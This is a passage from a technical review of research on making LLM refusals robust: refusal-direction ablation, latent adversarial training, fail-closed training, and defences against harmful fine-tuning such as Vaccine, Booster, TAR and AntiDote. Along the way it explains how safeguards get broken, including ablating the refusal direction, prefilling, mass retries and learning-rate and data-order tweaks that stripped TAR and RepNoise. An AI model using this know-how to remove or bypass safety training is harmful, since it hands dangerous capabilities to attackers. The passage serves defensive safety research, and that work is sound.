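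They computed each version's refusal direction in layer 14, from the activations at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They then removed that direction from every activation while the model answered harmful requests:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

Here h is an activation vector and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If r̂ points along the first axis, for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Researchers call this operation ablation.

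LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, though Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. They applied singular value decomposition to the differences between harmful and harmless activations to find the directions that account for most of the variation. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, 54% in the original and 49% in the model trained with embedding perturbations.

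Abbas and colleagues also reported a new weakness. After each model's own refusal direction was ablated, the LAT model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the model trained with embedding perturbations. Of the three models' directions, the LAT model's also reduced refusals the most when removed from the other two models. They conclude that LAT produces a more precise representation of refusal, which an attacker can extract and use.

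The comparison with the original model is weak evidence for this, since the difference is 18 requests out of 520 and the confidence intervals overlap. The concentration may not explain the weakness. The top direction's share rose only from 49% to 54%, while the second's rose from 5% to 20%, and an attack that removes one direction could leave much of the second in place.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, got a very different result from the same base model. Ablating the refusal direction raised the attack success rate to 66.5% for the original Llama-2-7B but only to 7.0% for a LAT version. They used targeted LAT, which may be more robust. They also counted harmful answers rather than refusals, so a garbled reply would count as a failure of the defence only in Abbas and colleagues' study. After the same ablation, however, LAT versions of Llama-3-8B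 and Gemma-2-2B gave harmful answers to 51.5% and 56.5% of requests.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Different-looking jailbreaks may work in much the same way inside the model. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) measured how four kinds of jailbreak shifted the activations of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. All four shifted them against the refusal direction, far more than chance would predict. When the researchers reset each activation's component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests during the jailbreaks, nearly all of the attacks failed. This is strong evidence that the attacks depended on suppressing that component.

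Their method, ReFAT, makes the model practise refusing without it. Instead of searching for a perturbation by following gradients, the trainer removes the refusal direction with probability p and minimises

L = −p log P(y | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(y | x) − log P(y′ | x′)

where y is a refusal of the harmful request x, and y′ is a helpful answer to the harmless request x′. The direction moves as the weights change, so the trainer recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. After training, the model runs with its activations intact.

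Yu and colleagues argue that removing the direction approximates the worst-case perturbation. They compared this with 99 random perturbations of equal length, and removing directions taken from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of them. But random perturbations are a weak comparison, and a gradient search could still find a much more damaging one.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates with a genetic algorithm. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released.

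| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.4% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Ablation | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

ReFAT's biggest advantage over LAT is against ablation, the perturbation used in its training. Neither method is clearly better against prompts. LAT did better on plain requests, GCG and AutoDAN, while ReFAT did better on PAIR and the human-written jailbreaks. LAT also looks less resistant to PAIR in this table than it did in the original experiments.

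ReFAT helped more on models that were easier to break. On Mistral-7B it cut PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%, and on Gemma-7B it cut GCG's from 61.4% to 11.6%. The attacks that still worked often pushed the model into another language or a colloquial style of English. Yu and colleagues think this happens because they computed the refusal direction from a narrow range of instructions, so using more varied instructions might help.

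Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their own comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

### Making refusal independent of any one direction

A model trained to refuse without one direction may simply come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong therefore repeat the process. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from systems that deny access when a part breaks, and call ordinary refusal training "fail-open", because suppressing one direction is often enough to make the model comply. Each round of their method has four steps:

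1. An optimiser searches for a direction that controls refusal, so that removing it makes the model answer harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.
2. The trainer adds this direction to those from earlier rounds, and builds a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all of them.
3. On harmful prompts, the trainer replaces every activation h with h − QQᵀh, which removes all the directions found so far.
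4. The model learns to refuse under this handicap, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version that did best on a small validation set. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 against six kinds of prompt attack. The table's ablation columns average the results of removing a direction found by comparing mean activations and removing one found by optimisation.

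| Model | Prompt attacks: original | Prompt attacks: LAT | Prompt attacks: fail-closed | Ablation: LAT | Ablation: fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 37.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 46.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | not reported | not reported |

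Across all five models, prompt attacks succeeded 1.64% of the time against fail-closed training and 2.08% against LAT, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Fail-closed training's advantage came entirely from PAIR. The other five attacks succeeded an average of 0.6% of the time against LAT and 1.5% against fail-closed training. This gap is largely due to an attack that scrambles the request's word order, which succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B.

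#### How redundant is the refusal?

When the researchers removed all ten training directions at once from the finished Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. In a control version trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, the same test raised the rate to 97%. So removing the earlier directions along with the newest one during training forces the model to build a separate way of refusing.

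But it doesn't rule out a new single point of failure. When the researchers ran the optimiser again on the finished Llama-3-8B, removing the one direction it found gave an attack success rate of 17.0%. That is still much lower than the original model's 93.0% and somewhat lower than LAT's 23.5%. The later rounds also seem to have little detectable effect, since the last five directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts.

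#### Prefilling and newer models

The gap was larger for prefilling. Fail-closed training cut prefilling's average success rate across the five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but prefilling still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time against Llama-3-8B. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a 6.8% success rate for prefilling against the same base model after LAT, though they used different requests and a different grader. LAT may have done better because its loss also trains the model away from the harmful answer itself, including its later words. Fail-closed training only teaches the model to produce a refusal, which helps less once a harmful answer has begun.

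Coalson and Hong also trained Granite-4.1-8B, a more recent model, and the average attack success rate against it fell from 46.0% to 1.9%. The model still answered all 50 harmless requests sampled from XSTest, a set of prompts that look dangerous but are not. Training with a rival method, DeepRefusal, gave a lower attack success rate of 0.7%, but the resulting model answered only 38% of the harmless requests. The comparison somewhat favors fail-closed training, because it had used 200 other XSTest prompts as examples of what to answer.

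### Training on personality statements

All of these methods need harmful requests to train on. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) instead applies LAT to 66 statements about personality. The model learns to agree with 45 desirable statements about traits such as cooperation and following rules, and to disagree with 21 undesirable ones about traits such as malice.

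On Llama-3-8B, this cut GCG's success rate from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, nearly matching ordinary LAT. It had much less effect on Llama-2-7B, cutting GCG's rate from 40% to 34% and PAIR's from 15% to 11%. Ordinary LAT reduced both rates to zero on Llama-2-7B, but the resulting model scored only 13% on a set of harmless requests.

Le and colleagues tested generalisation on six further collections of harmful requests, and the average failure rate fell from 6.9% for the original Llama-3 to 2.6% after training. This shows that training on personality can affect refusals that the training doesn't cover. The results do not support their stronger claim that the method generalises better than training on specific harms, because the paper has no LAT results on these collections.

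#### Does the personality content matter?

Le and colleagues also reversed the targets, training the model to endorse malice and reject cooperation. TAP, an attack similar to PAIR, then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% against the original model and 6% with the proper targets. PAIR, however, succeeded 3% of the time with either set of targets.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements also eventually reduced attack success, but they severely damaged general ability. The content of the statements may therefore matter more for keeping the model useful than for making it refuse.

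The July version trains the model only on undesirable statements, teaching it to disagree with all of them. On Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, this cut the success rates of plain harmful requests and most of the five jailbreaks to zero or nearly zero. This training could also make a model reject everything, so the researchers tested it on 1,000 harmless requests chosen to look harmful. It refused 66%, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for ordinary LAT. The May version had refused 97.3% on the same benchmark, so much of its apparent robustness may have been indiscriminate refusal.

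They also checked whether the results depended on a sentence in the training instructions that told the model it could refuse any question that conflicted with its values, and supplied the wording for the refusal. Training without that sentence still gave a success rate of only 4% on plain requests.

After training, Mistral-7B was oddly more vulnerable to plain harmful requests than to jailbreaks. Plain requests succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 3% for GCG and 1% for AutoDAN. The model may have learned to reject strange or elaborate prompts more than harmful ones, in which case the low jailbreak rates overstate its safety.

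### Adaptive attackers, reasoning models and agents

Many of these tests were adaptive in a limited sense. Coalson and Hong, for instance, ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh against each finished model. A determined attacker would design the attack around the defence. Against fail-closed training, they could search for prompts that suppress all the active refusal directions together. Existing jailbreaks already weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58% without targeting them. The July personality study also acknowledges that nobody built an attack on its self-assessment format.

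Attackers succeed much more often when they can retry many times. Coalson and Hong tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, such as shuffled or capitalised letters, and measured the share of requests for which at least one variation worked. On Llama-2-7B, the share was 98% for the original model, 20% for LAT and 14% for fail-closed training. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 82%, 10% and 12%. Both training methods made the attack fail on most requests, but the remaining success rates are many times higher than the averages for the six prompt attacks.

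Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, may need different methods. Coalson and Hong excluded them, partly because reasoning training might produce refusal mechanisms that no set of directions can capture. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations only at the prompt's tokens, but a reasoning model's own reasoning could lead it to comply thousands of tokens later. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the prefilling results, a few words after the prompt undid most of fail-closed training's protection in Llama-3-8B.

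There is even less evidence on agents. The attack tests score a model's reply to a harmful request, but an agent reads web pages and tool outputs, and has many chances to reverse an earlier refusal. The BLINDSPOT benchmark measures such reversals, so running it on models trained with and without LAT would show whether LAT makes them rarer.

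## How can alignment training rehearse later harmful fine-tuning?

SAM and latent adversarial training prepare a model for a disturbance of limited size. Harmful fine-tuning is also a weight perturbation, but it has a structure that those methods do not reproduce. If an attacker starts from weights θ₀ and takes K gradient steps, the total change is

θ_K − θ₀ = −η [ ∇h(θ₀) + ∇h(θ₁) + … + ∇h(θ_K₋₁) ]

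where h is the loss on harmful answers. Each gradient comes from a new position, so the attack can change direction as the slope changes, while SAM's single step relies on the slope at the starting point. The attack also follows a different loss. SAM looks for the direction that most raises the loss on refusals, whereas an attacker moves down the loss on harmful answers, and these directions need not coincide.

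Harmful fine-tuning can also move the weights much further than SAM does. On its first step, Adam, a standard optimiser for fine-tuning, changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At a typical rate of 0.00002, this moves the weights of an 8-billion-weight model a total distance of about 1.8, which is 180 times the SAM radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used in their Harry Potter test. Hundreds or thousands more steps may follow. Some defences therefore rehearse part of the attack during alignment training.

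### Four ways to put the attacker in the loss

An attacker usually wants a model that is both harmful and capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences and found that each is mainly meant to prevent one of these. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while "self-destruction" defences let it learn but are meant to wreck its general ability in the process.

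They also reduced the fifteen training objectives to four templates. All four templates build on an alignment loss L_align, which is the sum of a refusal loss and a loss L_c on ordinary tasks. L_h is the loss on harmful answers.

| Template | Training loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | Keep refusals working throughout a region around the weights |
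| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Strip useful structure from activations on harmful text |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | Control how the model behaves at θ′, the weights after a simulated attack |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Make progress on harmful answers damage ordinary tasks |

SAM-based unlearning and VAA, both described earlier, aim for a robust basin, a region where small changes to the weights do little to undo the training. Vaccine also trains against a perturbation δ, but applies it to activations. RepNoise, a 2024 method, is the main example of information removal, and pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise. Booster and TAR simulate harmful fine-tuning during alignment training and train the model to resist it.

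The look-ahead and robust-basin templates overlap. A simulated attack of one normalised gradient step is a perturbation with a fixed radius, so it differs from a robust-basin perturbation mainly in which loss sets the direction. Zloczower and colleagues list a method called AntiDote under the robust basin in their table, but describe it as look-ahead in their text.

The main criticism of all four templates is that they assume a limited attacker, modeled, for example, as a bounded perturbation or a short simulated attack, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public.

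### Vaccine: perturbing the layers during alignment

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service align a model once, then train copies of it on whatever data their customers upload. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) looks for a defence that these companies can apply before seeing any of that data.

They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a sentiment-classification task, mixed in varying amounts of harmful data, and measured how far the outputs of its attention layers moved on the original safety examples. With more harmful data, the outputs moved further and the model gave more harmful answers. They call this movement "harmful embedding drift" and identify it as the reason the model stops refusing harmful requests. The correlation is only weak evidence of causation, since harmful data changes many things in a model at once. But fine-tuning must cause some drift, because changing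 a layer's weights shifts its output.

Vaccine trains the model to refuse despite such shifts. Each update runs the model twice. The first run computes the gradient of the alignment loss L with respect to the output eₗ of each layer l, and uses it to set that layer's perturbation:

δₗ = ε ∇L(eₗ) / √( Σₖ ‖∇L(eₖ)‖² )

The second run adds these perturbations to the layers' outputs, and the trainer uses the new gradient to update the weights:

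θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ, δ)

The layers share one radius ε. If ε is 1 and a two-layer model has gradients of length 3 and 4, the perturbations have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, so the more sensitive layer gets the larger one. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only selected layers to save memory.

Vaccine is close to untargeted latent adversarial training with a single gradient step. It trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and needs no harmful answers, so the data is easy to obtain. However, this also means the perturbation follows the direction that most damages refusal, which may differ from the direction of harmful fine-tuning. In the original tests by Huang and colleagues, Vaccine cut the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary safety training.

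### Booster: slowing the attacker's first step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, made use of harmful answers as well. They found that fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful data made its loss on harmful answers fall quickly, while fine-tuning on harmless data raised that loss slightly. Booster tries to slow the fall. It simulates one step of the attack, with a fixed length α:

θ′ = θ − α ∇h(θ) / ‖∇h(θ)‖

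Writing f for the loss on refusals, training then minimises

f(θ) + λ [ h(θ) − h(θ′) ]

The term in brackets is the drop in harmful loss that the simulated step achieves. The resulting update is

θ ← θ − η [ ∇f(θ) + λ( ∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′) ) ]

Like SAM, Booster saves computation by ignoring how the simulated step itself shifts when θ changes.

#### What the gradient difference does

If the harmful loss has the same slope at θ and θ′, the two gradients cancel and Booster's extra term has no effect. If the slope changes between them, the term pushes the weights towards where the loss is less steep. For small α, Booster roughly penalises the steepness of the harmful loss, ‖∇h‖, by the same approximation as for SAM.

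In an example with a single weight, the harmful loss decreases to the left. If the slope is 1.0 at the current weight and 1.4 after a simulated step to the left, the loss falls more steeply after the step. The difference is 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, and because the update subtracts this term, the weight moves right, away from the steeper drop. But if the slope after the step is 0.6, the difference is +0.4 and the weight moves left, towards a lower harmful loss.

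So flatness alone does not favour refusal. The harmful loss can also be flat where a model gives harmful answers fluently, and only the refusal loss f discourages training from settling there. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this in practice. Over 10,000 alignment steps, ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.6 to 3.9, while Booster raised it only to 1.7, which they call a strange phenomenon. This may be because Booster makes the opening words of a harmful answer unlikely, which could be enough to make the model refuse, but leaves the later words almost as likely as before.

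#### How well Booster worked

The researchers aligned Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 sentiment-classification examples, replacing some with harmful ones. A moderation model then classified the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests, and the table shows the percentage it classed as harmful.

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
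| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

These attacks ran for about 2,000 steps, so rehearsing a single step protected the model over a much longer run. The protection weakened as the attack grew. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, fine-tuning took about 5,000 steps, and the rate was 50.9% with Booster and 75.3% without it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster lowered the rate only from 40.7% to 36.7%, perhaps partly because the attack ran for about 7,000 steps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found in *Panacea* that a model with this kind of defence can still learn harmful knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps.

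Booster is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the simulated step size α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the rate of harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, compared with 31.8% with no simulated step. Setting λ to 100 was about as bad. But Booster needed few harmful examples. The rate after the attack was 5.1% when alignment used 50 of them and 54.0% when it used 20. With the default 5,000, it was 4.0% in this comparison and 8.3% in the main one, apparently under the same settings. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise.

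### Extending Booster

#### Antibody

*Antibody*, a 2026 method, arrives at nearly the same update by treating the problem as one of sharpness. It measures how far the harmful loss could fall within a radius ρ:

L_sharp(θ) = h(θ) − min over ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of h(φ)

A single normalised step approximates the minimum, which makes L_sharp the same as Booster's bracketed term. With a constant λ, the update would also be the same as Booster's, but Antibody adjusts λ at every update. It sets λ to zero when the refusal gradient is already reducing L_sharp fast enough, and otherwise adds just enough of the sharpness gradient to meet the target.

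Antibody has two further parts. During alignment, it also trains the model to refuse at the weights θ′, after the simulated harmful step. Later, when a customer fine-tunes the model, it gives each example i in a batch a weight

wᵢ ∝ [ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(refusal | xᵢ) ]^(1/τ)

Here π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives the example's answer, π(refusal | xᵢ) is the probability it gives a standard refusal, and τ controls how strongly the examples' weights differ. Suppose τ is 1, one example's answer is ten times as likely as a refusal, and another's is a tenth as likely. The first example then counts 100 times as much as the second. This weighting should suppress harmful examples as long as the model is still more likely to refuse than to give the harmful answer.

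In tests on Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data, the average rate of harmful answers over four tasks was 7.0% with Antibody, 19.0% with Booster and 33.6% with ordinary safety training. Much of this advantage depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning. On a mathematics task, flattening the harmful loss cut the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, adding the example weights cut it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term cut it to 1.2%. Booster's rate on the same task was 9.1%, lower than with flattening alone, so the adaptive λ alone did not improve on Booster's constant one. Example weighting does not protect a model whose weights have been released, because an attacker can leave it out. The ablation does not test the refusal term without the example weighting, so it is unclear how well Antibody's full alignment stage would protect an open-weight model.

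In the same tests, Vaccine averaged 40.9%, which was worse than ordinary safety training. But in the *Booster* experiments, Vaccine improved on ordinary training by about five points on average across four tasks. The baselines also differ. After fine-tuning for sentiment classification with 20% harmful data, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 36.3% of the time in the *Antibody* tests and 61.7% in the *Booster* tests. Rates from separate studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model and task.

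#### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine perturbs activations and Booster perturbs weights, so a trainer can use both in one update:

θ ← θ − η [ ∇f(θ, δ) + λ( ∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′) ) ]

Here δ is Vaccine's perturbation. Huang and colleagues tested the combination of Vaccine and Booster in *Booster*, using a smaller alignment dataset. Across five attack sizes, the rate of harmful answers averaged 41.2% for the combination, 45.1% for Booster alone and 62.1% for Vaccine alone. The combination had a lower rate than Booster alone at every size, but its rate still reached 68.7% in the largest attack.

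In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on poisoned data, then measured harmful content and refusals separately. Combining Booster with activation perturbations gave the lowest content-harm score, 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, but Booster alone had the highest refusal rate, 50%. They suggest that perturbing activations mainly makes the content less harmful, while Booster's term mainly preserves explicit refusals.

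The idea is plausible but has very little evidence. The results rest on ten prompts and one run per setting, so a 50% refusal rate means five refusals, and one different answer would change it by ten percentage points. Akram and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that increasing λ, the strength of Booster's term, did not steadily increase refusals.

### TAR: rehearsing a longer attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated 64 steps of fine-tuning instead of one. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), works as follows:

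1. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the researchers first trained the model to turn its activations on hazardous text into fixed random vectors. To protect refusal, they started from a model that already refused.
2. The trainer samples an attack from a prepared set and runs it from the current weights. For biology, the set contained six attacks with different training data and learning rates.
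3. At intervals along the attack, the trainer computes a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on examples the attack did not use. This loss is low if the safeguard still works. Averaging its gradients over the simulated attacks gives g_TR.
4. The trainer returns to the weights from before the attack and computes a retention loss on ordinary text. This is the usual next-token loss plus the squared distance between the model's residual stream and that of the initial safeguarded model. Its gradient is g_retain.
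5. The trainer updates the pre-attack weights, then repeats the process from step 2:

θ ← θ − η( λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain )

The update contains a large approximation. An attack moves the weights from θ to θ + Δ, and Δ depends on θ through every step of the attack. The exact gradient is

(I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L_TR(θ + Δ)

where I is the identity matrix. TAR treats Δ as fixed, which removes ∂Δ/∂θ and leaves the gradient at the attacked weights. The trainer then applies this gradient to the original weights. SAM and Booster make the same kind of approximation, but over a single step.

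Both the initial safeguard and the simulated attacks contribute. In the biology experiment, the safeguard alone lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy rose to 61.6% after attack. Training with simulated attacks but no initial safeguard held accuracy after attack to 35.5%, but left it at 47.3% before attack.

#### Why entropy worked better than cross-entropy

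An attacker who wants to restore hazardous knowledge trains the model to lower its cross-entropy, the usual next-token loss, on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to defend against this by training the model so that its cross-entropy would be as high as possible after a simulated attack. The loss then rose sharply at the start of the attack, but the adversary quickly brought it down again.

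Maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all tokens, was more successful. Entropy eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. For a vocabulary of V tokens, entropy cannot exceed log V, or about 11.8 for Llama-3's 128,256 tokens. At that maximum, every token is equally likely, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also about 11.8, whatever the correct token is.

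One reason is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a huge value early in the attack can hide low later values in the average. Losses of 100, 2, 2 and 2 at four points average 26.5, which looks better for the defender than a steady 11.8, even though the attack has succeeded by the second point. Huang and colleagues ran into a related problem while developing Booster. When they maximised cross-entropy after a simulated step, the loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

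But Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in their comparison, so the lack of a limit cannot fully explain the difference. Another likely reason is that a model can have a high cross-entropy and still contain the hazardous knowledge. To make the correct token very unlikely, the model may have to represent which token is correct, and fine-tuning could then reverse its preference against that token. A model that spreads its probability evenly across tokens has less of a preference for an attacker to reverse.

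#### Results on restricted knowledge

The tests ran 26 different attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, with 500 steps per attack. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The after-attack figures are averages over all the attacks. The best rival is the existing safeguard with the lowest accuracy after attack.

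| Subject | No safeguard | Best rival after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Averaged over attacks, TAR did far better than the other methods in all three subjects. But the average overstates how well a defense protects a model, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works. Some of the attacks in the average trained only on harmless text or used a learning rate a tenth as high as the others. TAR was less consistent against some unfamiliar learning rates and against methods that train only a small number of added parameters.

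TAR's protection also depended on which attacks it rehearsed during training. An early version failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence. Adding a 64-step attack of this type to training reduced accuracy after the corresponding 500-step attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR can therefore generalise to attacks much longer than those it rehearses, but it can be seriously vulnerable to types of attack missing from its training.

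The attacker's loss stayed high for longer as the simulated attacks lengthened from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64. The researchers later corrected an error that had made some test data orders the same as those in training. After the correction, protection was still consistent for 500 steps but varied with the data order at 1,000.

TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points before any attack, but harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology-restricted model on economics text raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

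#### Results on refusal

For refusal, the researchers replaced entropy with the direct preference optimization loss, so that the model would still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer after each simulated attack. They then fine-tuned the finished model in five ways on 541 examples of compliance with harmful requests.

TAR made refusal only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before that fine-tuning, TAR had made the model easier to jailbreak with prompts alone, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the original. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

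These attacks were also fairly short, at about 170 steps with the usual batch size. By the end of training, the model almost always preferred refusals throughout the simulated attacks, so the weak result suggests that what it learned did not transfer well to a new harmful dataset. Refusal may also be a harder target because the harmful knowledge stays in the model.

### AntiDote: training a network to attack

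Simulating dozens of fine-tuning steps for every update is slow. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) replaces the simulation with a second neural network that generates harmful weight changes directly.

The attacking network takes the language model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and generates a change to the weights of the layer they came from. Each change is low-rank, meaning it is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix needs 131,072 numbers instead of the roughly 16.8 million needed for an unrestricted change.

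Training alternates between the attacker and the defender. While the language model stays fixed, the attacking network learns to generate changes that make the model prefer the harmful answer y⁻ to the safe answer y⁺. The attacking network then stays fixed while the language model learns to minimise

L_safe = −log σ( log π_adv(y⁺|x) − log π_adv(y⁻|x) )

where π_adv gives the model's probabilities with the harmful change in place. The trainer computes a separate capability loss with that change removed, so that the attack does not interfere with learning ordinary tasks. This loss combines next-token prediction with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

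AntiDote's attacker keeps adapting, which is an advantage over a fixed set of simulated attacks, but it does not closely imitate fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produces one weight change that has to work for every prompt, while the attacker can generate a new change for each prompt, which makes it more like an activation perturbation. The attacker also generates each change all at once, whereas fine-tuning reduces the harmful loss over many steps.

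Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on data that was 20% harmful. The rate of harmful answers, averaged over the ten models, was 38.6% with ordinary safety training, 9.6% with Booster and 7.4% with AntiDote. The 78% reduction they highlight compares AntiDote with ordinary safety training on the largest model. AntiDote's gain over Booster is much smaller, and Booster did slightly better on one of the ten models.

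AntiDote also kept harmful answers low against most of 52 attacks, which included jailbreak prompts, changes to activations and changes to weights. Booster and TAR did slightly better against prompts that framed a request as hypothetical or surrounded it with harmless instructions. The AntiDote paper suggests that such prompts make the model's activations look ordinary, so a defence trained on activation patterns may miss them.

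### Making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model

The self-destruction defences that Zloczower and colleagues describe are designed for the case where an attacker lowers the harmful loss. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, then trains the model at the resulting weights to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. It uses the same look-ahead template, but aims to make the attacked model useless instead of keeping it safe.

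SEAM instead trains the model so that its gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions. A small fine-tuning step on harmful data, −ηg_h, changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about −η g_h·g_c, where g_h is the harmful gradient and g_c the ordinary one. If their dot product is negative, the ordinary loss rises as the harmful loss falls. SDD aims for the same effect through its training data, which pairs harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers. Later fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers should then disrupt its general ability to follow instructions.

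The coupling that SEAM creates is only guaranteed near the released weights, since both gradients change as the weights change. An attacker may also train on ordinary tasks alongside the harmful ones, which could repair some of the damage. Honest customers can trigger the damage too. Tamirisa and colleagues found a similar side effect in TAR, where attacks that failed to restore hazardous knowledge also left the model with poor general knowledge. They warn that anyone fine-tuning such a model for a legitimate purpose must keep restricted material out of the data or risk poor performance.

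## How long does the protection last under continued fine-tuning?

A safeguard's developers usually choose the attacks that test it, including how many steps each attack runs. Since late 2024, other researchers have repeated some of these attacks with different settings or let them run longer. In most cases, the safeguards held up much worse than their developers had reported.

### Small changes that broke TAR and RepNoise

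In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the published TAR and RepNoise models in nearly the same way as the developers had. The original RepNoise tests always presented the fine-tuning data in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 model after the same attack.

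TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that two attacks on its biology safeguard failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on hazardous questions to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each reached more than 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker can keep the best of several runs.

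Switching from the developers' training code to a standard library made the attacks on both models more reliable. Changing the learning-rate schedule also made attacks on TAR more reliable. In the attacks that tended to fail, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. With a schedule that avoided the jump, the loss fell smoothly and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's protection therefore seems to depend partly on unstable training, which an attacker can avoid.

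Fine-tuning on unrelated data also undid much of the protection. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model again answered many harmful requests. Training the TAR model on ordinary biology text, which covers knowledge its developers had meant to preserve, restored most of its accuracy on hazardous questions. This text shouldn't have retaught the hazardous material, so the model had probably retained it all along, as the "wrapper" account predicts.

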